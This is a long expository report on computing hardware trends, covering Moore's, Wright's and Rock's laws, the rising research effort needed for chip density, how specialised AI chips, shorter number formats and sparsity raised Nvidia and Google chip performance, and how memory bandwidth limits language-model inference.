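Amdahl's law describes the limit on dividing work among cores. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, even an unlimited number of cores can make it at most ten times faster.

The last rate in the table rests on only a few years of data, and newer results show faster growth. *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) uses the same family of benchmarks and finds growth of 10.5% a year since 2017. The figures don't contradict each other, because that analysis describes average desktop computers, while Hennessy and Patterson follow the fastest processors. The average desktop also improved much more slowly than the fastest processors in the boom years, by about 26% a year in the 1990s. It became ten times faster in the decade after 1992 and took another twenty years to do so again. Growth has fallen by more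 than half on both measures.

### Storage and bandwidth

Three more "laws" cover data storage and transmission. They are named after Mark Kryder, who was a senior executive at the disk maker Seagate; Jakob Nielsen, a web usability specialist; and Phil Edholm, who worked at the network company Nortel. The recent rates below are rough calculations from the products or standards listed.

| Law | What it measures | Original rate | Recent rate |
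| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kryder's | data per unit of disk area | about 40% a year (2009 projection) | about 9% a year (1 terabyte per disk platter in 2011, 3 in 2024) |
| Nielsen's | speed of the fastest home internet connections | 50% a year (1998) | still about 50% a year up to the early 2020s |
| Edholm's | data rates of wired and wireless links | doubling every 18 months, or 59% a year (2004) | about 16% a year for Ethernet standards (100 gigabits per second in 2010, 800 in 2024) |

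Only Nielsen's law has kept its pace, and it describes the fastest internet connection on sale rather than the typical one. Delays have also shrunk far less than data rates have grown. Hennessy and Patterson calculate that over 25 to 40 years, the bandwidth of processors, memory, networks and disks improved 400 to 32,000 times, while the delay for a single operation improved only 8 to 91 times. A disk's delay depends partly on how fast it spins, and the fastest models went from 3,600 to 15,000 revolutions per minute, which cut the average wait for the data to rotate into position from about 8 milliseconds to 2.

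### How far to trust the charts

All these trends depend on the unit on the vertical axis, which differs from chart to chart. Moravec counted instructions, while Nordhaus measured speed as a multiple of a person's. Kurzweil changed units partway through. From 2000 onward, his curve assumes the simpler calculations of neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this brought his forecasts forward by about six years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* found that an axis in a 2001 draft of Nordhaus's paper differed from other sources by a factor of about ten million, probably because of a labelling mistake.

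The same difficulty affects measurements of AI chips. Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 36% a year. Chips that also handle shorter numbers gained more, but an operation on a shorter number involves less work. Benchmarks for ordinary processors change too. SPEC retired its 2017 set in November 2026 in favour of a new one. Even tests of the same machines can give different results. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on 30 computers from 1998 and 1999, and performance per dollar grew 46% a year on one and 27% on the other. The benchmarks' publishers could not explain the difference.

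Errors of this kind matter less over a century than over a decade. Nordhaus's data contain about 43 doublings between hand calculation and 2006, and a tenfold error would add or remove only about three. But an error that large would be nearly as big as a whole decade's gain in computations per joule at the recent rate.

Whoever draws the chart chooses the machines, usually with the trend in mind. Kurzweil picked 49 famous ones. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), an update of Kurzweil's chart, the investor Steve Jurvetson explains that each dot marks the best price-performance of its day. This rule is reasonable if the author applies it throughout, but it doesn't show the price-performance most buyers got. A chart with few points per decade can also leave out disappointing years.

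Peak speed overstates progress if machines use a smaller share of it as it rises. It is the number of operations a machine could perform per second if every part were always busy, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) dismisses it as a computer's speed "when it is doing nothing". In 2004 test results that Hennessy and Patterson reproduce, two types of supercomputer reached only 5–10% of their peak on three of four scientific programs. Supercomputer rankings instead use speed measured on a benchmark. The top machine's speed on it grew 87% a year from 1993 to 2006, but Nordhaus suspected that builders had tuned their machines to the benchmark. They had also made the machines bigger, and the 2006 leader contained 131,072 processors.

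Finally, an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential until late. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit already reached. Suppose a technology starts by doubling every two years, or growing 41% a year. When it reaches a tenth of its limit, it is still growing 37% a year, a change that would be too small to see amid the scatter in most of these charts. A little over six years later, it is at half its limit and growing 19% a year.

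### Has a new technology taken over?

Kurzweil accepts that every technology's S-curve levels off, but argues that another technology then takes over, as had already happened at least four times. Nordhaus's figures offer some support, since the weak decade after 1975 came just before the strongest one. In 2011 the National Research Council also accepted that performance had grown exponentially throughout the twentieth century, though it considered Kurzweil's exact numbers open to debate.

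This answer is hard to refute on its own because it includes no deadline for the next technology. But Kurzweil also published a formula for his curve, with a doubling time of 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. He used it to predict that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023.

The LessWrong essay *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* defends the curve by adding one product from that year, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card. It concludes that the trend has continued essentially unabated. The card launched at $269 and could perform about 21.5 trillion operations per second at standard precision. At that price, $1,000 in 2001 dollars bought about 140 trillion operations per second, less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil predicted. Counting operations on shorter numbers, which is closer to what Kurzweil had in mind, closes some of the gap. The defence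 looks convincing mainly because the chart covers so many powers of ten that a hundredfold shortfall is barely visible.

The rate of improvement has also fallen short of Kurzweil's theory, which requires growth to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. That is well ahead of TSMC's gains in density but slower than the growth Nordhaus measured between 1985 and 2006.

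Graphics processors and other parallel chips partly took over after 2005. They kept the price of computing falling for work that programmers can split into thousands of simultaneous pieces, including neural networks. Earlier changes of technology helped more generally, as when replacing relays with vacuum tubes sped up any calculation. Parallel chips also still depend on silicon transistors, whose S-curve is flattening. Nanotubes, optical computing and the other successors that Kurzweil listed in 2001 have not replaced silicon transistors.

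## Why did the doubling last for decades?

Moore's law lasted because each generation of chips opened new markets, and the sales paid for more research and a more expensive factory for the next generation. Chipmakers also learned from mass production and planned together with their suppliers, but neither seems enough to explain half a century of doubling. If a similar trend elsewhere also depends on growing research budgets, it will slow when the budgets stop growing.

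### Learning by producing

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described how the cost of building an aeroplane fell as the factory built more of them. Wright's law is usually written C = aQ^(−w), where C is the cost of one unit, Q is cumulative production (every unit made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how steeply cost falls as Q grows. Whenever Q doubles, cost is multiplied by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so if the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs $80 and the 4,000th costs $64.

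If production grows exponentially, the formula gives a steady fall in cost over time, even though it doesn't include time as a variable. Suppose Q = Q0 × e^(gt), where t is time in years and g is the growth rate. Then C = a × Q0^(−w) × e^(−wgt). Everything before the last factor is constant, so cost falls exponentially at the rate w × g. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. For example, if production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by 20% every two years. A graph of cost against time then cannot show whether experience or something else caused the fall.

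*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well such laws would have predicted the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, aluminium, beer and solar power, using 10 to 39 years of data on each. It fitted each law to the data before a past date, then compared the law's forecasts with what happened next. The paper used "Moore's law" much more broadly than usual, for a law in which cost depends only on time. In the other laws, cost depends on cumulative production, annual production or a combination.

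Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the time-only law came close. The differences between laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so Sahal's condition held and the two laws were hard to distinguish using the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction by similar amounts.

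Even a perfect fit would not show that experience lowers costs, because cheaper goods sell more, which raises production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided this problem by studying American arms production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs largely determined orders. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling. Across hundreds of products, experience and a general time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs, though their shares varied widely between products.

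Chips fit Wright's law less neatly than armoured cars do. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better manufacturing of a fixed design. Chipmakers, however, replace their designs every few years. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Irwin and Klenow, which found evidence that learning carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next in only two of seven cases. Learning by producing therefore better explains why each generation became cheap than why the next one arrived.

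### Shared targets

A new process needs new lithography machines, masks, chemicals and measuring tools at the same time, so a supplier that finishes two years early has no customers, and one that finishes late delays everyone else. To coordinate this work, the American industry produced a national roadmap in 1994, and an international one followed after 1998. The roadmaps laid out what future chips would require and which problems still had no solution. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016) describes the purpose as finding future obstacles early enough for companies and researchers to work on them together.

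Many people call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy because each company expected its rivals to double density on schedule and had to keep up or lose customers. In *Moore's Law*, Intel executive Holt (2016) called the law the industry's "guiding principle" for 50 years.

Coordination helps explain why the doubling was so regular, but it can't be the whole cause, because component counts had been growing exponentially for some 35 years before the first national roadmap. A shared target also couldn't overcome physical limits. Clock speeds stalled around 2005 even though the international roadmap was in force.

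The international roadmap ended in 2016. Its final edition predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because making them smaller would no longer pay, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). Semiconductor Digest's *The Last Technology Roadmap* noted that only a few companies were still developing new manufacturing processes by then. The engineers' association IEEE started a successor. Its first edition, IRDS's *More Moore* (2016), forecast that performance gains up to 2024 would come mainly from reducing parasitics, the unwanted resistance and capacitance in a circuit.

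Density kept rising after 2021, but the final roadmap's forecast was more accurate on cost, since transistors probably became more expensive with N2. The industry gave up the roadmap when shrinking was already getting harder and most of the competing manufacturers had dropped out, so its loss may not explain the slower progress.

### Rising research effort

By 2014, doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They used a simple piece of accounting:

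growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes a constant growth rate of 35% a year, which is the logarithmic rate for a doubling every two years (0.693 / 2). It measures research effort by adding up the semiconductor research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. There were 21 or 22 doublings in that period, so each took on average about 14% more research effort than the one before.

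The size of the increase depends on which companies' research is counted. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues also weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, which reduced the increase to 8-fold. A broader measure gave a 26-fold increase. The increase for Intel alone was 347-fold, but that mostly reflects the growth of one young company, which had 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. The blog Nintil counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, which manufacture chips or tools but don't design chips, and found an 8-fold increase between 1995 and 2015. TSMC was also growing quickly from a small base in those years.

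*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) objects that the result follows from the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly calls constant exponential growth an odd baseline. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their claim is about exponential growth. The dispute matters little for explaining what sustained the doubling, because under either definition the industry kept up the same percentage growth while greatly expanding its research.

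The objections about talent and the purpose of research are stronger. Bloom and colleagues assume that salaries reflect ability, so their measure gives less weight to less talented researchers. But in 1956 the founder of Shockley Semiconductor, its best-paid researcher, earned only five times as much as the worst-paid, and researchers' output probably differs by more than that. If the best people later left for software companies, the chip industry would have needed more researchers even without ideas getting harder to find.

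Guzey and colleagues start from the 8-fold increase, halve it because semiconductor research now serves more kinds of product, and divide by four to account for lost talent, which leaves no increase. They present this as a hypothetical and think it extremely unlikely that the required effort really stayed constant. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, starts from the 18-fold figure and calculates that, for productivity to have stayed constant, the share of semiconductor research aimed at packing in more transistors would have had to fall from 100% to about 5%.

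An 8-fold increase in research effort is easier to defend than an 18-fold one, because it leaves out much of the unrelated research. Even with the 8-fold figure, each doubling took about 10% more effort than the last. If the doubling slowed before 2014, that percentage would be higher.

### Factories that fewer companies can afford

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the prediction that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or grows 19% a year. Measured costs have risen more slowly. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) puts the increase at 11% a year over 25 years, a doubling every 6.6 years, or at 13% a year including the cost of developing the manufacturing process. Bajarin's estimates for N5 and N2 capacity imply that costs have risen roughly 10–13% a year since 2020, so the trend has continued.

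The chip market grew by only 5% a year between 1996 and 2016, which was not enough to cover these costs. The remaining manufacturers made up the difference by taking over the customers of companies that gave up. The number of manufacturers with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2014–2016, and one of those, GlobalFoundries, then abandoned the next node. If the manufacturers had been the same size, each survivor's market share would have grown by 14% a year. Together with market growth, that would have more than covered a 13% rise in costs.

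Consolidation can't continue for long with three companies left. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* projected that the leading edge would support only one manufacturer sometime between 2026 and 2032, and presented this as evidence that the trends had to change. Since then, demand for AI chips has changed the economics. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC expected its sales to grow by 44% in 2026, far above the 5% growth of earlier decades.

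### How the gains compounded

Progress in chips helped produce further progress in two ways. Engineers used faster computers to design the next chips and run the factories. Sales also grew as chips improved, and the market expanded from a few military and space projects to more than two billion personal computers. The income let Intel alone spend $183 billion on research and factories in about a decade.

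Faster computers helped, but they were not enough on their own. Engineers in 2014 had far better machines than engineers in 1971, yet each doubling required many times the research effort. Growing sales had to pay for the additional research. *Below the Surface* (2026) argues that physical limits and rising costs both made the work harder, and that their effects are difficult to separate.

The cycle can also run in reverse. As processors improved more slowly, people kept their computers longer. By 2016, the typical replacement time had risen from four years to five or six, according to Intel's chief executive at the time. Slower progress also made specialised chips more attractive. A specialised chip twice as fast as an ordinary processor had to sell about a million units to justify its extra cost when ordinary processors improved by 48% a year, but only 81,000 when they improved by 8% a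 year.

AI has sharply increased the demand for chips and the money available for research. How this affects progress depends on what drives the trend.

| Driver of the trend | If production grows twice as fast | If research effort doubles once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time alone | no change | no change |
| Learning by producing | cost eventually falls twice as fast | no change unless production rises too |
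| Shared targets | no change until companies agree on earlier dates | no change until companies agree on earlier dates |
| Research effort | faster progress if sales pay for more research | faster progress at first, then a gradual slowdown |

We can work out the last case from the 18-fold figure. Suppose research effort doubles and then stays at the new level. Transistor counts would at first double every year instead of every two. But each doubling makes the next one 14% harder, so after about five doublings, a little over seven years, doubling would again take two years, and progress would still be slowing. To keep doubling every year, the industry would have to increase its effort by about 14% a year, compared with 7% before. Duplicated work would make the initial gain smaller.

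So far the AI boom has raised TSMC's sales without restoring the old gains in density, even in the process planned for 2028. New processes take years to develop, so more research money could still have an effect later. Manufacturers should learn faster from making newer products, such as large multi-chip packages, because cumulative production of these is still small and can double quickly.

AI research may follow the same pattern as chips. Clancy cites a 2020 thesis in which Besiroglu found that research effort in computer vision grew about tenfold while progress on standard tests did not visibly speed up. If that still holds, even a constant rate of progress in AI requires growing research effort, whether from people or AI systems.

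## How much does chip design add to smaller transistors?

Chip design has made AI chips far faster than smaller transistors alone would have, but some of the biggest improvements can't be repeated. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed Nvidia advertised for running AI models on a single chip rose about 1,000-fold, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chips became 17 times faster. The remaining factor of about 60 came from using shorter numbers, skipping multiplications by zero and adding circuits for matrix multiplication. These methods do little for most other programs.

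### Why a specialised chip wins

A general-purpose processor, or CPU, runs a program in small steps. For each one, it must fetch and decode an instruction, find the numbers and schedule the work. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, puts the energy of one instruction on a phone-class CPU at 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Adding two 16-bit integers takes 0.032 picojoules, about 1/8,000 of that. The overhead varies with the processor and the operation, and *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* puts it at 10 to 4,000 times the energy of a simple operation.

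CPUs also predict which instructions a program will need next and start on them early. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) reports that an Intel Core i7 threw away 19% of its instructions on average because of wrong predictions.

Moving data takes even more energy than arithmetic. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, while reading one 32-bit number from memory outside the chip takes 640 picojoules, about as much as 170 multiplications.

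Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, avoids much of this waste. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications but only 2n² input numbers, so the chip uses each number n times. If it keeps the numbers close to the arithmetic circuits, it rarely has to go back to memory. The order of the steps is also fixed in advance, so the chip doesn't have to predict which step comes next.

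Nvidia's GPUs do this work in tensor cores, circuits that multiply two small matrices with a single instruction. Fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules whatever the instruction does, so an instruction that does more arithmetic uses less of this energy per operation. The shares below follow from Dally's energy figures.

| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead as a share of all energy |
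| --- | --- | --- |
| One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 picojoules | 95% |
| Four 16-bit products, added together | 6 picojoules | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 picojoules | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 picojoules | 16% |

Google's TPUs use a larger structure called a systolic array. The first TPU, in service since 2015, has a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers. Each multiplier holds one of the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Inputs move across the grid from neighbour to neighbour, so each one is used in 256 multiplications after a single read from memory. Running totals move down the grid. The grid completes 65,536 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, about 100 times as many as a single CPU core. Hennessy and Patterson report that on six of Google's common inference tasks this TPU was on average 29 times as fast as a CPU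 and more than 80 times as energy-efficient. Some of that advantage came from using 8-bit numbers.

### Shorter numbers

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, with some bits for the scale and others for the digits. A standard 16-bit number has one bit for the sign, five for the scale and ten for the digits. Shorter numbers take less memory and less energy to move, and they save even more in the multiplier. Binary multiplication, like long multiplication on paper, multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the work grows roughly with the square of the length. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes about 15 times the energy of an 8-bit one.

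Using fewer bits makes numbers less accurate. A 4-bit format can represent only 16 values. If these are whole numbers, the chip has to round 1.5 to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Dally prefers a logarithmic format, in which each value is a fixed percentage larger than the last. With four bits, its worst error is 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format of the same length. Multiplying two numbers in the logarithmic format only requires adding their logarithms, but adding the numbers is harder.

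Errors in single numbers matter less than these percentages suggest, because each result in a neural network is the sum of many products and the rounding errors partly cancel. Designers can also give every group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that the few available values cover only that group's range. A small Nvidia test chip used this method to run BERT, a language model from 2018, in 4-bit arithmetic with negligible loss of accuracy. It performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times as many as Nvidia's H100 chip at 8 bits. But the test chip measured only 0.153 square millimetres and reached that figure at a very low voltage, so a full-sized product would probably gain less.

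According to Hennessy and Patterson, developers in 2019 regularly ran models with 4- to 16-bit numbers, and training often worked with 16-bit numbers. For Rubin, its current AI chip, Nvidia now quotes a 4-bit speed for training as well.

### Where the 1,000-fold gain came from

Dally compares Nvidia's K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, with its H100 of 2022, which performed 4,000 trillion. He divides the gain into four factors (16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000). His update, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), added Nvidia's B200, which brought the total gain to 5,000-fold in twelve years.

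| Source of the gain | By 2023 | By 2024 | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number formats | 16-fold | 32-fold | two more halvings, from 4 bits to 1 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5-fold | 12.5-fold | at most 1.2-fold, from removing the last 16% of overhead |
| Manufacturing | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | slow gains, at a rising cost per transistor |
| Sparsity | 2-fold | 2-fold | more, if models work with fewer weights |
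| Chip size | none | 2-fold | more, if customers pay for more silicon |

Number formats cannot shrink below one bit. If each halving doubles speed, as the step from 8 bits to 4 did, going from 4 bits to 1 would quadruple it. The real gain would be smaller, since a 1-bit number can take only two values and the scales for each group of numbers also need storage.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips can skip them when two of every four weights are zero, which doubles the chips' rated speed. Developers get this benefit only if they can set half of a model's weights to zero without making its answers worse. A chip that skipped three of every four weights would double the speed again, but fewer models would still give good answers with that many weights set to zero.

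Dally expected better formats, sparsity and data movement to improve efficiency about tenfold more, a large gain but far less than the 1,250-fold improvement in operations per joule that he reports for the previous twelve years. The gain in speed was larger, at 5,000-fold, because power also rose fourfold.

The total speedup is easier to establish than how much each change contributed. The Next Platform, describing the same talk, credits only a factor of 4 to shorter numbers and 100 to the design of the chip. The chips' specifications suggest a different breakdown. By Epoch AI's figures, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 17 times faster on the H100 than on the K20X. The H100's tensor cores, using 19-bit numbers, are about seven times faster still. Moving to 16 bits, then to 8 bits, then to sparse models doubles the speed each time, which again gives a total speedup of about 1,000 times.

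Tensor cores and shorter numbers contributed nothing to the 17-fold gain, so most of it must have come from more and faster transistors and more power to run them. Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing therefore looks too low as a measure of the transistors' contribution. He probably counted the benefit of the extra transistors that made room for the new circuits as a gain from design.

### Huang's law against measured progress

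People call the rapid improvement of Nvidia's chips "Huang's law", after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a post on Nvidia's blog, credits IEEE Spectrum with the name. A thousandfold gain in ten years amounts to doubling every year. Epoch AI measured a gain of 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic across many makers' chips, which compounds to only 22-fold in a decade.

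Comparing the H100 with Rubin, which reached full production in 2026, shows how one pair of chips can produce such different rates. Speeds are in petaFLOP/s, or thousands of trillions of operations per second. "Dense" means the chip skips no zeros, and the last two rows of speeds exclude the tensor cores.

| Measure | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline speed | 4 (8-bit, sparse) | 50 (4-bit, sparse) | 12.5 |
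| 8-bit, dense | 2 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| 16-bit, dense | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 32-bit | 0.067 | 0.130 | 1.9 |
| 64-bit | 0.034 | 0.033 | 1.0 |
| Large pieces of silicon | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Power | 0.7 kilowatts | 1.8–2.3 kilowatts | 2.6–3.3 |

The headline speed grew 88% a year and the 16-bit speed grew 41%. Rubin also contains two pieces of silicon, each about 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size manufacturers can make, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). The power figure for Rubin comes from Hashrate Index, a trade site, and is less certain than the rest. If it is right, Rubin performs only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, and 2.7 to 3.4 times as many 8-bit operations.

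Both rates are correct, but the 16-bit figure understates the gain for developers whose models work just as well at 8 bits, and the headline figure overstates it for anyone who needs more bits per number or cannot use sparsity.

Real programs also fall short of a chip's peak. On Dally's chart, Nvidia's A100 of 2020 is ten times as fast as the V100 of 2017, but its peak at 16 bits without sparsity is 2.5 times as high. *Defying Moore*, an article on chip economics, reports that the A100 ran six standard AI programs only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast as the V100. Peak arithmetic can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also counts memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

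Price also complicates the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36–66%. To avoid counting shorter numbers as progress, it multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. The estimate covers all AI chips sold each quarter, weighted by spending. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, because buyers kept ordering the H100 and similar chips. It then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, came to account for most spending.

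A trend with one such jump in three years would look different if it started or ended a few quarters earlier, but a longer comparison gives almost the same rate. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, and it has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or about 47% a year.

Google's chips have improved about as fast as Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's data, 16-bit speed rose 20-fold from the TPU v2 in 2017 to the TPU v6e in 2024, as it did from Nvidia's V100 to its GB200 over the same period. The v6e performs 2.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI's price for the v6e is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while its price for the GB300 includes Nvidia's profit. Google's newer chips are considerably faster than the v6e. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google,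 shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip.

### A golden age or a wall?

Hennessy and Patterson, who won the Turing Award for their work on processor design, expected specialised chips to bring a "new golden age" like the 1980s. They argued that general-purpose processors could no longer improve quickly, so designers would have to fit chips to particular kinds of work. Such chips can run many steps in parallel, keep data where it is needed and drop unneeded precision. Programming languages made for one field make it easier to match a program to the chip. Hennessy and Patterson declined to predict which designs would win, but the use of GPUs and TPUs in AI has since supported their case for specialised chips.

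Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, replied that specialised chips still get most of their improvement from transistors. They used data sheets for 2,613 processors to estimate how much faster a chip should become from its transistors, size and power alone. Dividing the actual gain by this estimate gives the factor due to better design, and a result of 1 means design added nothing. Chips for mining Bitcoin improved 510-fold, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of 1.7 for design. Graphics chips drew game images 13 to 16 times faster across five generations of manufacturing, and design contributed a factor of 1.0 to 1.6.

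In Fuchs and Wentzlaff's data, design helped most when miners first moved from general processors to specialised chips, and later specialised designs added less. The blog Computer Architecture Today explains that miners all compute one fixed function, so there are few ways left to do it better. Neural networks were a younger field, and design had improved their performance up to sixfold on reprogrammable chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected that these chips would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster before transistors stopped shrinking, which they expected at 5 nanometres.

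Manufacturers have since gone beyond 5 nanometres, so that limit was set too early, but a rough version of the same calculation for Nvidia's latest chips fits the argument. According to Nvidia, Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell. Its 16-bit speed is also about 1.6 times as high, so design added almost nothing there. Its 4-bit training speed is 3.5 times as high, which leaves a factor of 2.2 for design, though faster transistors or more power may explain part of that. Designers still found large gains, but in the shortest number format, which can be halved the fewest times more.

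In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) modelled the next eight generations of manufacturing. With present methods, specialised chips would have to become at least 78 times as large and 117 times as expensive to keep improving at the old pace. Yu and Wentzlaff suggest that chips that can switch between several tasks would save much of that area.

*Defying Moore* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its simulations, a well-designed 12-nanometre chip could beat both the A100 and the H100, which use newer processes, though a simulated chip is weaker evidence than a working one. It also models a typical language model that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on moving data in bulk and 10% on short delays. Going from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster, cuts the delays by a factor of about 2.6 and leaves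 the data transfers unchanged. The program then takes 0.64/14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10/2.6, or 34%, of its original time, so it runs 2.9 times as fast. The same equation limits the gain from better arithmetic circuits. Even infinitely fast arithmetic alone would make the program only 2.8 times as fast, because the data transfers and delays would still take 36% of the original time.

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* predicts a "fast lane" for work that suits specialised chips and a "slow lane" for everything else. Designing and making a specialised chip with the latest process cost about $80 million in 2018, so a field needs many buyers as well as a large speed-up to justify one. Even a chip 100 times as fast as a CPU has to sell about 15,000 units to pay off when CPUs improve by 8% a year. Fields that are too small to buy that many, or whose programs gain little from specialisation,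 have to keep using CPUs, which are improving slowly.

Some scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia's basic 64-bit speed has hardly changed over three generations, at 34, 40 and 33 trillion operations per second. Nvidia says that memory limits many of these programs more than arithmetic does, and that its tensor cores can imitate 64-bit matrix multiplication by using several passes with shorter numbers. This method tripled 64-bit matrix speed between the H100's generation and Rubin. Nvidia projects that some simulations will run about three times as fast on Rubin, so scientists still benefit from chips built for AI, though much less than AI developers do.

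## What do memory, networking and whole-system design add?

An AI chip's memory, its links to other chips and its software determine how much of its arithmetic speed developers can use. Nvidia says that designing all of these together made its Blackwell chips 35 to 50 times as energy-efficient as the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Outside tests support gains of that size when a very large language model has to answer quickly. In training, Blackwell's advantage is about fourfold per chip, partly because each chip has more silicon and uses more power.

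### Why a fast chip sits idle

A chip can calculate only as fast as numbers arrive from memory. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline rule uses it to set a ceiling on speed:

achieved speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The large matrix multiplications in training have a high intensity because the chip uses each number many times. Generating text has a very low intensity because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. With a single user, the chip uses each weight for just one multiplication and one addition. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the chip does four operations per byte.

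Nvidia's GB300, a later version of Blackwell, can perform 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and reads 8 trillion bytes per second from memory. If a workload performs four operations for each byte read, memory limits the chip to 32 trillion operations per second, about 0.2% of its peak. Reaching the peak would take 1,875 operations per byte.

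In *InferenceX Articles*, SemiAnalysis applies the rule to GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights. A server with eight B200 chips reads 64 trillion bytes per second, and the model needs about 21 billion bytes of weights for each token, so one user could receive at most 3,047 tokens per second. The best result with ordinary software was 256 tokens per second. Most of the shortfall comes from delays rather than bandwidth. A GPU normally generates text by running thousands of small programs one after another, and starting and stopping each one takes time. Software called TileRT replaces them with a single program that runs continuously. It reached 494 tokens per second with 8-bit weights. Memory bandwidth limits that setup to about 1,500, and each server could answer only one request at a time.

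Operators usually answer many requests together, because the chip can then read each weight once and use it for all of them. In the simplest case, about 470 simultaneous requests would bring a GB300 up to 1,875 operations per byte. The real gain is smaller because the chip must also read a separate record of each conversation, called the key-value cache. Answering requests together also makes each user wait longer. In one SemiAnalysis test, raising the response speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

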